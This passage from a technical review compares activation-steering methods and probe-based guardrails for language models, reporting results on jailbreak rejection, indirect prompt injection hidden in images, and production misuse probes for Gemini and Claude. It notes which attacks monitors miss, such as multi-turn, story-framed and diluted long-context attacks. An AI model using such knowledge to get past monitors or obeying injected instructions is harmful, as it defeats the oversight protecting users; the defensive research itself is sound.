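A developer may want a model to refuse several specific kinds of request rather than "harmful" ones in general. Lee and colleagues tested this with hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 everyday prompts to fit each category. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became a request for three actions in a heist. For each category, they extracted a condition vector by contrasting 700 of its prompts with 3,500 drawn from the other four categories and the original everyday prompts.

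The program can then combine the tests with logical rules. Under the rule "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse", it adds the refusal vector when either test detects a match. Each test can use its own layer. In Hermes 2 Pro, the legal opinion test runs at layer 4 and the hate speech test at layer 7. Separate tests give developers more control than a single definition of harm. For example, a health company may want its chatbot to give medical advice that another company's chatbot should refuse.

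However, using more tests can produce more false alarms. If each of five tests wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts, and the errors are independent, then about 9.6% of harmless prompts ($1 - 0.98^5$) will be flagged by at least one test. The combined rate is lower if the tests tend to make errors on the same prompts.

Reversing a comparison makes the model refuse everything except one category. A developer could use this to confine a chatbot to health questions. The reversed test also worked on kinds of request not used in the extraction, including gambling and malware, because the model refuses whatever doesn't resemble the permitted category. It worked better when that category was very different from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other requests more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions, which have more in common with ordinary questions.

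### CAST on mathematics problems

The harmless prompts in the CAST test were everyday instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how the method handles other harmless text. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They disguised 100 harmful questions with each of seven jailbreak methods and had GPT-4o judge whether the model rejected each attempt. They also measured performance on four sets of harmless prompts. XSTest contains safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. AlpacaEval compares the model's answers to general prompts with those of a reference model. The other two are GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics set. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent.

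| Method | Jailbreaks rejected | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48.0 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 81 | 45 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 65 | 37 |
| CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84 | 46 |

CAST answered nearly as many of the deceptively worded safe questions as the unedited model, but it solved none of the mathematics problems. It also scored zero on both mathematics sets in the other two models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate, which classified mathematics as harmful. This is plausible because extracting a condition vector from harmful requests and everyday instructions does not ensure that equations fall on the harmless side.

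A faulty gate can't fully explain the result in Llama, though. A gate that opens on every problem should have the same effect as adding the refusal vector to every prompt, and Llama still scored 65% on GSM8K when Sheng and colleagues did that with their own refusal vector. The vector and strength in their version of CAST must therefore have damaged mathematics more than their own vector did. In Qwen and Gemma, adding their own vector to every prompt reduced both mathematics scores to 2% or less, so a faulty gate would be enough to explain the results in those models.

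Sheng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. CAST is very sensitive to its settings, so a grid search that included mathematics among the harmless prompts might have found a better threshold. The result still shows that a gate can pass a test of harmless prompts yet fail completely on an ordinary kind of request that the test left out.

### AlphaSteer's null space

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, has no threshold. It computes the steering vector from the hidden state with a matrix $\Delta$:

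$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

The matrix should give $\Delta h = 0$ for harmless prompts, so they pass through unchanged, and $\Delta h = r$ for harmful ones, where $r$ is a refusal vector. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

To meet the first condition, they collect the hidden states of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and require $\Delta H_b = 0$. Every row of $\Delta$ must then be perpendicular to every harmless state. The vectors that satisfy this form the null space of $H_b$. To find it, they compute the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared scores of the harmless states along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no harmless state extends in that direction at all. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the matrix

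$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$$

projects any hidden state onto the null space and turns every harmless state into zero. If $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$, the first condition holds for any choice of $\tilde{\Delta}$.

That leaves $\tilde{\Delta}$ free to meet the second condition. Let $H_m$ hold the hidden states of harmful prompts, and let $R$ hold one copy of $r$ for each. Sheng and colleagues minimise

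$$\lVert \tilde{\Delta} P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \tilde{\Delta} P \rVert^2$$

where the second term discourages large entries that fit quirks of the training prompts. This is ordinary regularised regression, and the solution is

$$\tilde{\Delta} = R H_m^{\top} P^{\top}\left(P H_m H_m^{\top} P^{\top} + \alpha P P^{\top}\right)^{+}$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices without an ordinary one.

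In two dimensions, suppose that the harmless states are (2, 0) and (3, 0), so $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. Suppose also that there are $N$ harmful training states, all at (2, 1), and that $r$ is (1, 2). The formula then gives

$$\Delta = \frac{N}{N + \alpha}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Sheng and colleagues use 2,000 harmful prompts and an $\alpha$ of 10, which makes the fraction 0.995, close enough to 1 to ignore here. The harmless state (3, 0) gets no edit, and the harmful state (2, 1) gets the full refusal vector. The state (3, 0.1), which is almost harmless by this measure, gets a tenth of that vector, (0.1, 0.2). AlphaSteer therefore combines the gate and the edit in one operation. However, the state (2, −1) gets (−1, −2), which pushes the model *away* from refusing, because a linear map like $\Delta$ reverses the edit when the sign changes. CAST's test ignores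 the sign.

The guarantee for harmless prompts is weaker in practice. Sheng and colleagues used nearly 15,000 of them, and their hidden states probably have at least a small component in every direction of the 4,096-dimensional space. They therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. Harmless states still have small components in the corresponding directions, so they receive small edits. A new kind of harmless prompt could receive a larger edit if its hidden states have larger components in those directions.

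Mathematics could have been such a case, because the harmless training prompts included 900 problems from the MATH training set, which gave AlphaSteer an advantage over a gate without them. Sheng and colleagues tested this by removing all mathematics from the training data. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% in Llama, but fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen and from 79% to 78% in Gemma. Each score comes from only 100 problems, so these drops could be due to chance. A measure of how well the harmless examples cover the hidden states of mathematics prompts fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, which helps explain why accuracy changed so little.

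Across the seven attacks, AlphaSteer raised the average share of jailbreaks rejected from 20.6% to 97.3% in Qwen and from 24.7% to 98.2% in Gemma, while keeping scores on all four harmless benchmarks within three points of the unedited models' scores. In Llama, it did worst against an attack that hides the request in a cipher, rejecting 63% of those prompts. The training prompts included none of these attack methods. Sheng and colleagues also tested an attack that optimises the prompt with full access to the model and the steering method. AlphaSteer rejected 95.5% of those attempts, and the unedited model rejected 57.5%.

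The strength still needs careful tuning. Under one version of an attack that scrambles the request, the model rejected 0% of requests at $\lambda = 0.4$, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5. AlphaSteer also needs more computation than CAST because it multiplies the hidden state by a full matrix at each edited layer, while CAST needs only a few vectors. The extra computation is still small compared with the rest of the model's, and fitting the matrices took 90 seconds. Sheng and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters and no reasoning model.

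### Setting the strength for each token

CAST makes one decision for the whole prompt, and that decision is all or nothing. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, give each token its own gate value $g$ between 0 and 1. If $T(h)$ is the result of any steering method, their method, DSAS, uses

$$h' = (1 - g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

When $T$ adds the vector $\alpha v$, this becomes $h' = h + g\,\alpha v$, so the gate simply scales the steering coefficient. The gate value comes from a logistic regression at each layer:

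$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the gate to separate sentences that show the unwanted behaviour from a control set of neutral sentences that the edit should leave alone. Contrastive methods usually have only two sets, one each for the unwanted and desired behaviour. The control set matters when the desired behaviour is narrow. For example, if the goal is to produce refusals, a gate trained to separate harmful prompts from refusals would learn nothing about ordinary questions.

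Suppose $w$ is (0, 4) and $b$ is −2. The state (2, 1) gets a gate value of 0.88, the state (2, 0.5) gets 0.5 and the state (3, 0) gets 0.12. The state (2, −1), which CAST could not distinguish from (2, 1), gets 0.002 because the regression keeps the sign of the second coordinate. The gate value never reaches zero, so a harmless token like (3, 0) still receives 12% of the edit.

The gate acts on individual tokens but is trained on hidden states averaged over each sentence, because a sentence's label doesn't show which of its words are toxic. It is also trained on an unedited model, although in use, edits at earlier layers change the states it receives. If an earlier edit has already moved a token towards the neutral side, the gate at the next layer weakens the edit there. A version trained together with the edits performed about as well, which suggests that this mismatch does little harm.

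They tested DSAS on toxic language, with only 32 sentences in each training set. For every method, they report the lowest toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows toxicity scores, in per cent, on prompts designed to provoke toxic answers.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
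| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Adding the gate reduced toxicity in all three models because it allowed stronger edits within the same limits. AlphaSteer's results are weaker than in its own paper. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that its large matrix overfits when training data is scarce. They chose the settings using the same scores they report, so all the methods might do worse on new prompts.

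In all three cases in the table, CAST's MMLU accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the unedited model's, because the limits ruled out settings that did more damage. This suggests that developers can avoid zero scores like those in mathematics above by checking performance on other tasks while choosing the settings.

A gate can protect unrelated prompts without improving the edit itself. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Given the start of a story about an old man with two sons, the model with ungated contrastive activation addition switched to writing about computer code. With DSAS, the gated method, at twice the strength, it continued the story. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the ungated edit failed to remove the bananas. DSAS removed them, but the text became nonsense about numbers and files.

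When the regression can't separate the two sets, its values stay near 0.5 and every token gets about half the edit. This is effectively ordinary steering, so it brings back the problem the gate was meant to solve, though Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues regard it as a harmless fallback. In the banana test, they avoided it by skipping layers where the regression was less than 75% accurate.

Base rates affect a graded gate as well. The regression was fitted to equal numbers of toxic and neutral sentences, so a value of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a sentence is toxic in a balanced sample. If only one sentence in 1,000 is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability below 1%, but DSAS would still apply 90% of the edit. A developer could correct for this by lowering $b$, but this would also weaken the edits on toxic text.

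DSAS uses one gate value for all of a token's coordinates, whereas *GAPS* gates each coordinate separately. This allows finer control, but individual coordinates may not be meaningful, so experiments are needed to tell whether it helps.

### The smallest edit that is enough

A gate can also calculate how large an edit each hidden state needs. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this to defend models that process images, video and audio against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in material the model is meant to analyse, for example as text in a picture, and the model follows it instead of the user's request. A refusal direction helps little here, because the hidden instruction may be harmless in itself, such as a request to display an advertisement.

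Lu and colleagues train a linear probe to distinguish a model that is following the user from one that is following the attacker. Its score is $w \cdot h + b$, and positive values indicate the attacker. They want every edited state to score $-\tau$ or less, where the margin $\tau$ reflects how far typical user-following states lie from the boundary. Subtracting $\alpha w$ from the hidden state gives the score

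$$w \cdot (h - \alpha w) + b = w \cdot h + b - \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Setting this equal to $-\tau$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\ \frac{w \cdot h + b + \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right)$$

If a state already meets the margin, the fraction is zero or negative, so the maximum is zero and the program makes no edit. Moving along $w$ is the shortest way to reach the margin, because any movement perpendicular to $w$ would add length without changing the score.

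If $w$ is (3, 4), $b$ is −4 and $\tau$ is 1, the state (2, 1) scores 6. The formula gives $\alpha = 7/25 = 0.28$, and the edited state (1.16, −0.12) scores exactly −1. The state (1, −1) scores −5 and is left unchanged. The formula requires $w$ at its full length, but Lu and colleagues define their basic edit with a unit vector, for which the denominator would have to be $\lVert w \rVert$. Using 0.28 with a unit vector would move the state only a fifth of the necessary distance and leave it on the attacker's side, with a score of 4.6.

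ARGUS places this edit between two other probes. The early probe checks for a hidden instruction, and ARGUS edits only if the probe detects one. The late probe checks whether the model is still following the attacker after the edit. If it is, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal. The edit has a fixed strength for the first token of the answer, and the formula sets its strength from the second token onwards.

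In the image test, the defence cut the share of hidden instructions that the model carried out correctly from 25.1% to 0.1%. It raised accuracy on the user's own question from 30.9% to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% the model achieved on images without an attack. It didn't change accuracy on those clean images. The results for video and audio were similar, and the defence added 3 to 6 milliseconds per sample.

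The formula contributed little. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with a fixed strength, accuracy on the user's question fell by 0.4 points for images and 0.8 for audio, and rose by 0.2 for video. Removing the final check had a larger effect on safety, raising the success rate of the attack on images from 0.1% to 4.3%. The first probe detected almost every attack, which explains the unchanged accuracy on clean inputs. But every attack used the same type of trigger phrase and asked the model to print a random string. More varied attacks, or images that contain legitimate instructions, such as a photographed recipe, would be a harder test.

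Activation capping, which Anthropic introduced in its paper on the "Assistant Axis" (January 2026), follows a similar rule. The direction $u$ tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual character as an assistant. When the score along $u$ falls below a limit $\kappa$, the program raises it to the limit and no further:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \kappa - h \cdot u)\,u$$

This is the ARGUS formula with $w = -u$ and $b + \tau = \kappa$. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a limit of 1, the state (2, 1) scores 2 and doesn't change, while (1, −1) scores −0.2 and moves to (1.72, −0.04), which scores 1. A false alarm does less harm under such a rule than under CAST. If a developer sets the limit so that 5% of ordinary states fall below it, the program will edit all of those states but will hardly move the ones just below the limit. With CAST, a prompt that barely passes the test gets the full refusal vector.

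## Editing compared with monitoring, prompting and retraining

Every gate in the previous section triggers an edit. A developer could instead keep the test but use a high score only to raise an alarm. Either design can wrongly flag a prompt, such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller. If the program adds a refusal vector, the nurse may get a refusal or a vaguer answer than the model would otherwise have given, and nothing in the text shows that an edit took place. If the program raises an alarm, the model can still produce its own answer, and a reviewer or a second classifier can check the prompt, the answer and the score before the nurse sees anything. Some of this advantage is lost if the system blocks the answer automatically and nobody reads the records, though the developer can still count the blocks.

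The other ways of controlling a model have their own typical failures.

| Safeguard | What a mistake does | What a developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to hidden states | Changes the answer, perhaps subtly | A log of edits, or a second run without the edit |
| Alarm from a probe | Sends a harmless prompt to review, or blocks it | The prompt, the score and the unedited answer |
| Instruction in the prompt | Has no effect, or makes the model overdo the behaviour | The instruction and the answer, both in plain text |
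| Fine-tuning | Changes behaviour on unrelated prompts too | The answers of the original model |
| Edit to output probabilities | Changes the choice of words | The probabilities before and after the edit |

All of them can also miss a harmful request, in which case the model answers it.

### A probe on one layer

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, tested how little a monitoring guardrail needs. They used four text-generating models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't write any. At each layer they computed the direction

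$$w = S^{-1}(\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ are the average hidden states of the two groups and $S$ measures how the states vary within each group. This is the mean difference corrected for correlations between coordinates, and it points the same way as the least-squares probe described earlier. They kept the layer where this direction best separated 100 validation prompts, and trained a linear classifier there on 500 labelled prompts.

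They compared these probes with guardrail models, which are separate language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Test | Probe on Llama 3.2 3B | Best guardrail model |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 | 0.875 |
| Law | 0.979 | 0.801 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.957 | 0.879 |
| Social media messages | 0.794 | 0.699 |
| Prompt injection | 0.874 | 0.683 |
| Implicit hate speech (ToxiGen) | 0.744 | 0.668 |

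The comparison favours the probes because each was trained on 500 examples from the same dataset as its test prompts, while the guardrail models were applied to every domain without further training. In some domains, safe and unsafe prompts also seem easy to separate by vocabulary. A linear classifier on the vectors that enter the first layer of BERT, an older encoder, achieved an AUROC of 0.97 for education and 0.98 for human resources. (The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.) So a high score in these domains doesn't show that the probe has found the model's concept of safety. On ToxiGen, where the hate speech is mostly implicit, a classifier on these vectors achieved only 0.73, and the probes also did worst there.

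Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the direction has a causal role. They subtracted a multiple of the unit vector $\hat{w}$ from the hidden states of unsafe prompts and fed the results into the same probe, which labelled nearly all of them safe. But, as in the calculation behind ARGUS, subtracting enough of a probe's own direction must make its score negative, whatever that direction tracks. The model never generated text from the edited states, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses the direction.

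The results on speed are more convincing. Selecting the layer, training the probe and classifying about 250,000 ToxiGen texts took 974 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B. Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the guardrail models, took 13,383 seconds. If a developer already runs Llama 3.2 3B to answer users, the probe adds even less computing time, because the model has already computed the hidden states.

### Rules built from smaller concepts

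A single "unsafe" score gives a reviewer little information. *GAVEL* divides misuse into smaller parts, which it calls cognitive elements, such as making a threat, building trust or asking for personal information, and combines them with logical rules. CAST, the conditional method described earlier, can also combine conditions this way, but each of its conditions covers a whole category of request. One GAVEL rule against phishing messages is roughly to refuse if the model is creating content *and* is telling someone to click a link, grant access or provide personal information. Writing an ordinary newsletter meets only the first condition, so the rule doesn't block it.

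To collect examples of an element such as threats, the developers give the model a threatening sentence and ask it to think about threats while revising the sentence. They record the attention outputs at several layers, which are contributions to the residual stream rather than the hidden states. A small recurrent network then learns to recognise 23 elements from 300 examples of each. While the model writes, the program tracks which elements have appeared and checks the rules. If a rule applies, a reviewer can see the rule and the tokens that triggered it. The developer can correct a bad rule without retraining the model or the recurrent network, as long as the necessary elements already exist.

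In tests with Mistral 7B on nine kinds of misuse, the rules had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on harmful and harmless conversations) of 0.96. A classifier trained on the same activations to recognise whole categories reached 0.92 and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless conversations on average, while the rules flagged almost none. But GPT-4.1 wrote all of these conversations, and on UltraChat, a public collection of general conversations, the rules wrongly flagged 8.8%.

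The rules may explain part of that. The rule for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, so it also covers a neutral summary of a voting system. The program also usually keeps elements for the whole conversation, so two unrelated passages can together cause a rule to apply. A reviewer could find and fix these errors, but at a rate of 88 in 1,000 conversations there would be a lot to review.

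Monitoring activations helped most when the harm was hard to see in the text. When attackers diluted a harmful conversation with harmless chatter, a GPT-4 judge that read the text detected only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions. The rules applied to activations detected more than 85% in every category. Monitoring added 0.21 milliseconds per token to Mistral's usual 31.8. The paper lists steering as one possible response to an alarm, but tests only detection.

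### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Detection is hard because these requests closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and because the prompts can be very long. In the long-context tests, harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

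A probe that averages its scores over all tokens misses short attacks in very long prompts. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −0.5. The average is about −0.5, almost the same as it would be without the attack. A probe that takes the highest score instead detects the attack, but a single high-scoring harmless token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues observed both problems. Their averaging probe missed 99.1% of long attacks. One of their maximum-score probes missed none but flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts.

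The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd token, but a short attack can still fill a window. The table shows error rates in per cent, alongside those of Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the same prompts.

| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
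| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks hidden in a story, missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The selected probe performs about as well as the language model overall, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It does better on long attacks and known jailbreaks, but much worse on attacks spread over several turns or hidden in a story. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

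These figures come from offline test sets. If they held in use and one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the probe would correctly flag about 91 of every 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 700, so only one alarm in nine would be correct. The probe would be a poor basis for automatic refusals, but it is good enough to choose which prompts to check further. Kramár and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When they referred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

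### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one text classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a written "constitution" of harmful and permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, which puts a linear probe in front of a text classifier.

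The probe reads the hidden states of every layer while Claude writes its answer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Each label used to train such a probe applies to a whole exchange. A dangerous answer may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag them too. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score $\bar{z}_t$ at token $t$, then weight each token's contribution to the training loss in proportion to $e^{\bar{z}_t}$. If one token has a smoothed score of 3 and another has −3, the first gets more than 99% of their combined weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening low scores with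 almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm dominates the loss, which suits a system where one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and computes a final score, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination did better than either alone, apparently because a probe and a text classifier make the same errors less often than two text classifiers do.

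Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment that did not affect what users saw. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalations would not have led to a refusal. If each escalation had triggered a refusal vector instead, thousands more answers per 100,000 queries would have changed.

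The 0.05% figure includes correct refusals, so false refusals affected at most 0.05% of traffic. CAST's false refusal rate on Qwen 1.5 1.8B was far higher, at 2.2%, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic's system detects a much narrower kind of harm.

The paper compares the 0.05% rate with the original system's 0.38%, which exaggerates the improvement. Its comparison of four systems does not support an improvement that large.

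| System | Computing cost, earlier version = 100 | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe refused slightly more queries than the two intermediate systems. It clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it is more robust is less certain. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that extracted substantial detail on more than five of eight dangerous questions. At the earlier version's rate, that many attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 such vulnerabilities, and would have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

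### Prompting and fine-tuning on AxBench

Developers usually change what a model writes by prompting or fine-tuning it, so these are the main alternatives to editing its hidden states. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all three approaches on the same concepts. It tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Methods that needed training data received 72 positive examples per concept, plus 72 negative ones if they could use them.

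For the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($a$), for following the instruction ($b$) and for fluency ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

and counts as zero if any part is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, while a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question gets nothing. Wu and colleagues chose each method's strength on half of the instructions and measured its score on the other half.

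Prompting did best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Most edits, including the mean difference, were well behind, and sparse autoencoders did worse than the mean difference. In a separate test of concept detection, the mean difference was among the best methods.

Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 was the only edit that came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It learns one vector $w$ for both detection and steering. Training aims to make the score $\max(0, h \cdot w)$ predict whether the concept is present, and to make the positive answers more likely when $w$ is added to the hidden states. During training, the average of the highest detection scores in the text sets the strength of the edit.

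The way Wu and colleagues built their examples may have made the mean difference perform worse. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive answers, while Gemma itself wrote the negative ones, in response to different instructions. The difference between the averages therefore includes the consistent difference in style between the two models. Ye and colleagues' success with closely matched prompts suggests that better pairs might have narrowed the gap, but nobody has shown that they would change the ranking.

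In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted the earlier poor result for sparse autoencoders. It used labelled data to select and name their features, which then performed almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. The original result may therefore have come more from choosing the wrong features than from the features themselves. The paper doesn't challenge prompting's first place.

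Prompting's first place in AxBench is less relevant to guardrails because the benchmark didn't include users who tried to stop the model from doing what was intended, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A user who wants a harmful answer can write a prompt that argues against the developer's instruction, but can't directly remove a vector that the developer's program adds. A fair test for guardrails would repeat the comparison with users who resist the intended behaviour. Developers can also combine prompting and steering.

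### Training on hidden states

LoRRA, described earlier, trains a model to reproduce an edit to its hidden states, so that no program has to make the edit later. Circuit Breakers and RepBending also use hidden states in the training objective. *GAVEL* compares both methods with its own rules on nine kinds of misuse. The rules reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for RepBending and 0.69 for Circuit Breakers.

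Circuit Breakers scored 0.89 on phishing requests but only about 0.5, no better than guessing, on romance and online shopping scams. The researchers used released versions of these models unmodified where they existed, so the training may never have covered such scams. To fix a gap like this in a fine-tuned model, a developer has to collect examples, retrain the model and recheck its other behaviour. With a monitor, the developer can add a rule or retrain a small classifier without changing the model.

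### Editing output probabilities

A program can also change the scores a model has given to each possible next token, which doesn't require access to hidden states. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SWAI that does this without training. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in texts with the desired property, such as politeness, and in texts without it, then uses these counts to calculate how strongly the token is associated with the property.

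At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the scores of the 50 with the strongest association. This multiplies a boosted token's odds against an unboosted one by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. If two tokens were equally likely and only one got the bonus, its share of their combined probability would rise from 50% to 82%. Tokens outside the top 100 get no bonus, which helps keep the text fluent.

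On Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model recognised the intended reading level in 84.5% of the texts from SWAI and 37.1% of those from prompting. With three levels, guessing would give about 33%. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. However, An and colleagues used the base version of Llama, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, so prompting was bound to do badly. Their results therefore don't contradict AxBench's finding that prompting works best on chat models. They also didn't test any edit to hidden states, so the results can't show which kind of edit works better.

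Word counts also have confounds. The tokens most strongly associated with non-toxic text include "government", "company" and "season", while those associated with toxic text include "woman" and "black" as well as insults. Steering away from toxicity with this table could push a model towards news reports and away from certain groups of people. A developer can read the table and remove such words, but a vector of 4,096 numbers is much harder to check.

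### What is in use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both documented probes at production scale. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that misuse probes run in public versions of Gemini, but they don't give error rates from traffic on those versions. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic say their system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they report figures from a shadow deployment on real traffic.

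Neither paper reports live editing of hidden states in a product. Both systems use the probe's score to help decide whether to intervene, and leave the model's hidden states unchanged. A developer could still edit hidden states in a product without announcing it, and users would have no easy way to tell. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues suggested, as future work, feeding classifier signals directly into the process that selects each word of the model's output.

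## Unreliable edits and side effects

A developer who edits hidden states in a product has to test for four failures. The edit may have no effect, work on average but have the opposite effect on some inputs, damage abilities unrelated to the target behaviour, or weaken another safeguard, such as the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A test for one of these failures can easily miss the others. For example, an average score doesn't show whether some inputs moved the wrong way, and a mathematics exam doesn't measure refusals.

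### Prompts unlike the examples

Hao and colleagues found a case where steering had almost no effect. They extracted mean-difference vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from a large set of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as power-seeking. On held-out questions from the same set, moderate steering raised the share of answers that matched the target behaviour, for coefficients up to about 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model.

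They then created 540 questions closer to what users might ask, such as whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team. Llama 3 70B rated each answer for the behaviour and for coherence. On these questions the vectors made "no obvious difference", except perhaps for a faint signal at coefficients between −2 and 2.

The new questions differed from the old ones in wording, topic and answer format, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. The published curves also average over all the behaviours, which could hide a vector that worked well for one of them. Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector also came from answer letters, but it did change free-text answers. So the failure isn't inevitable, but a developer can't assume that a vector that works on multiple-choice questions will work on other kinds of questions.

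In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made a smaller change, keeping the multiple-choice questions but adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well without the instructions also tended to work well with them, though usually not as well, especially in Qwen 1.5 14B. They carried over best when the unedited model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem for guardrails, which developers need most when a prompt has pushed the model away from its usual behaviour.

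### Inputs that move the wrong way

Earlier tests of contrastive activation addition mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each question separately, using 40 datasets. Their measure starts from the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{positive answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{negative answer})$$

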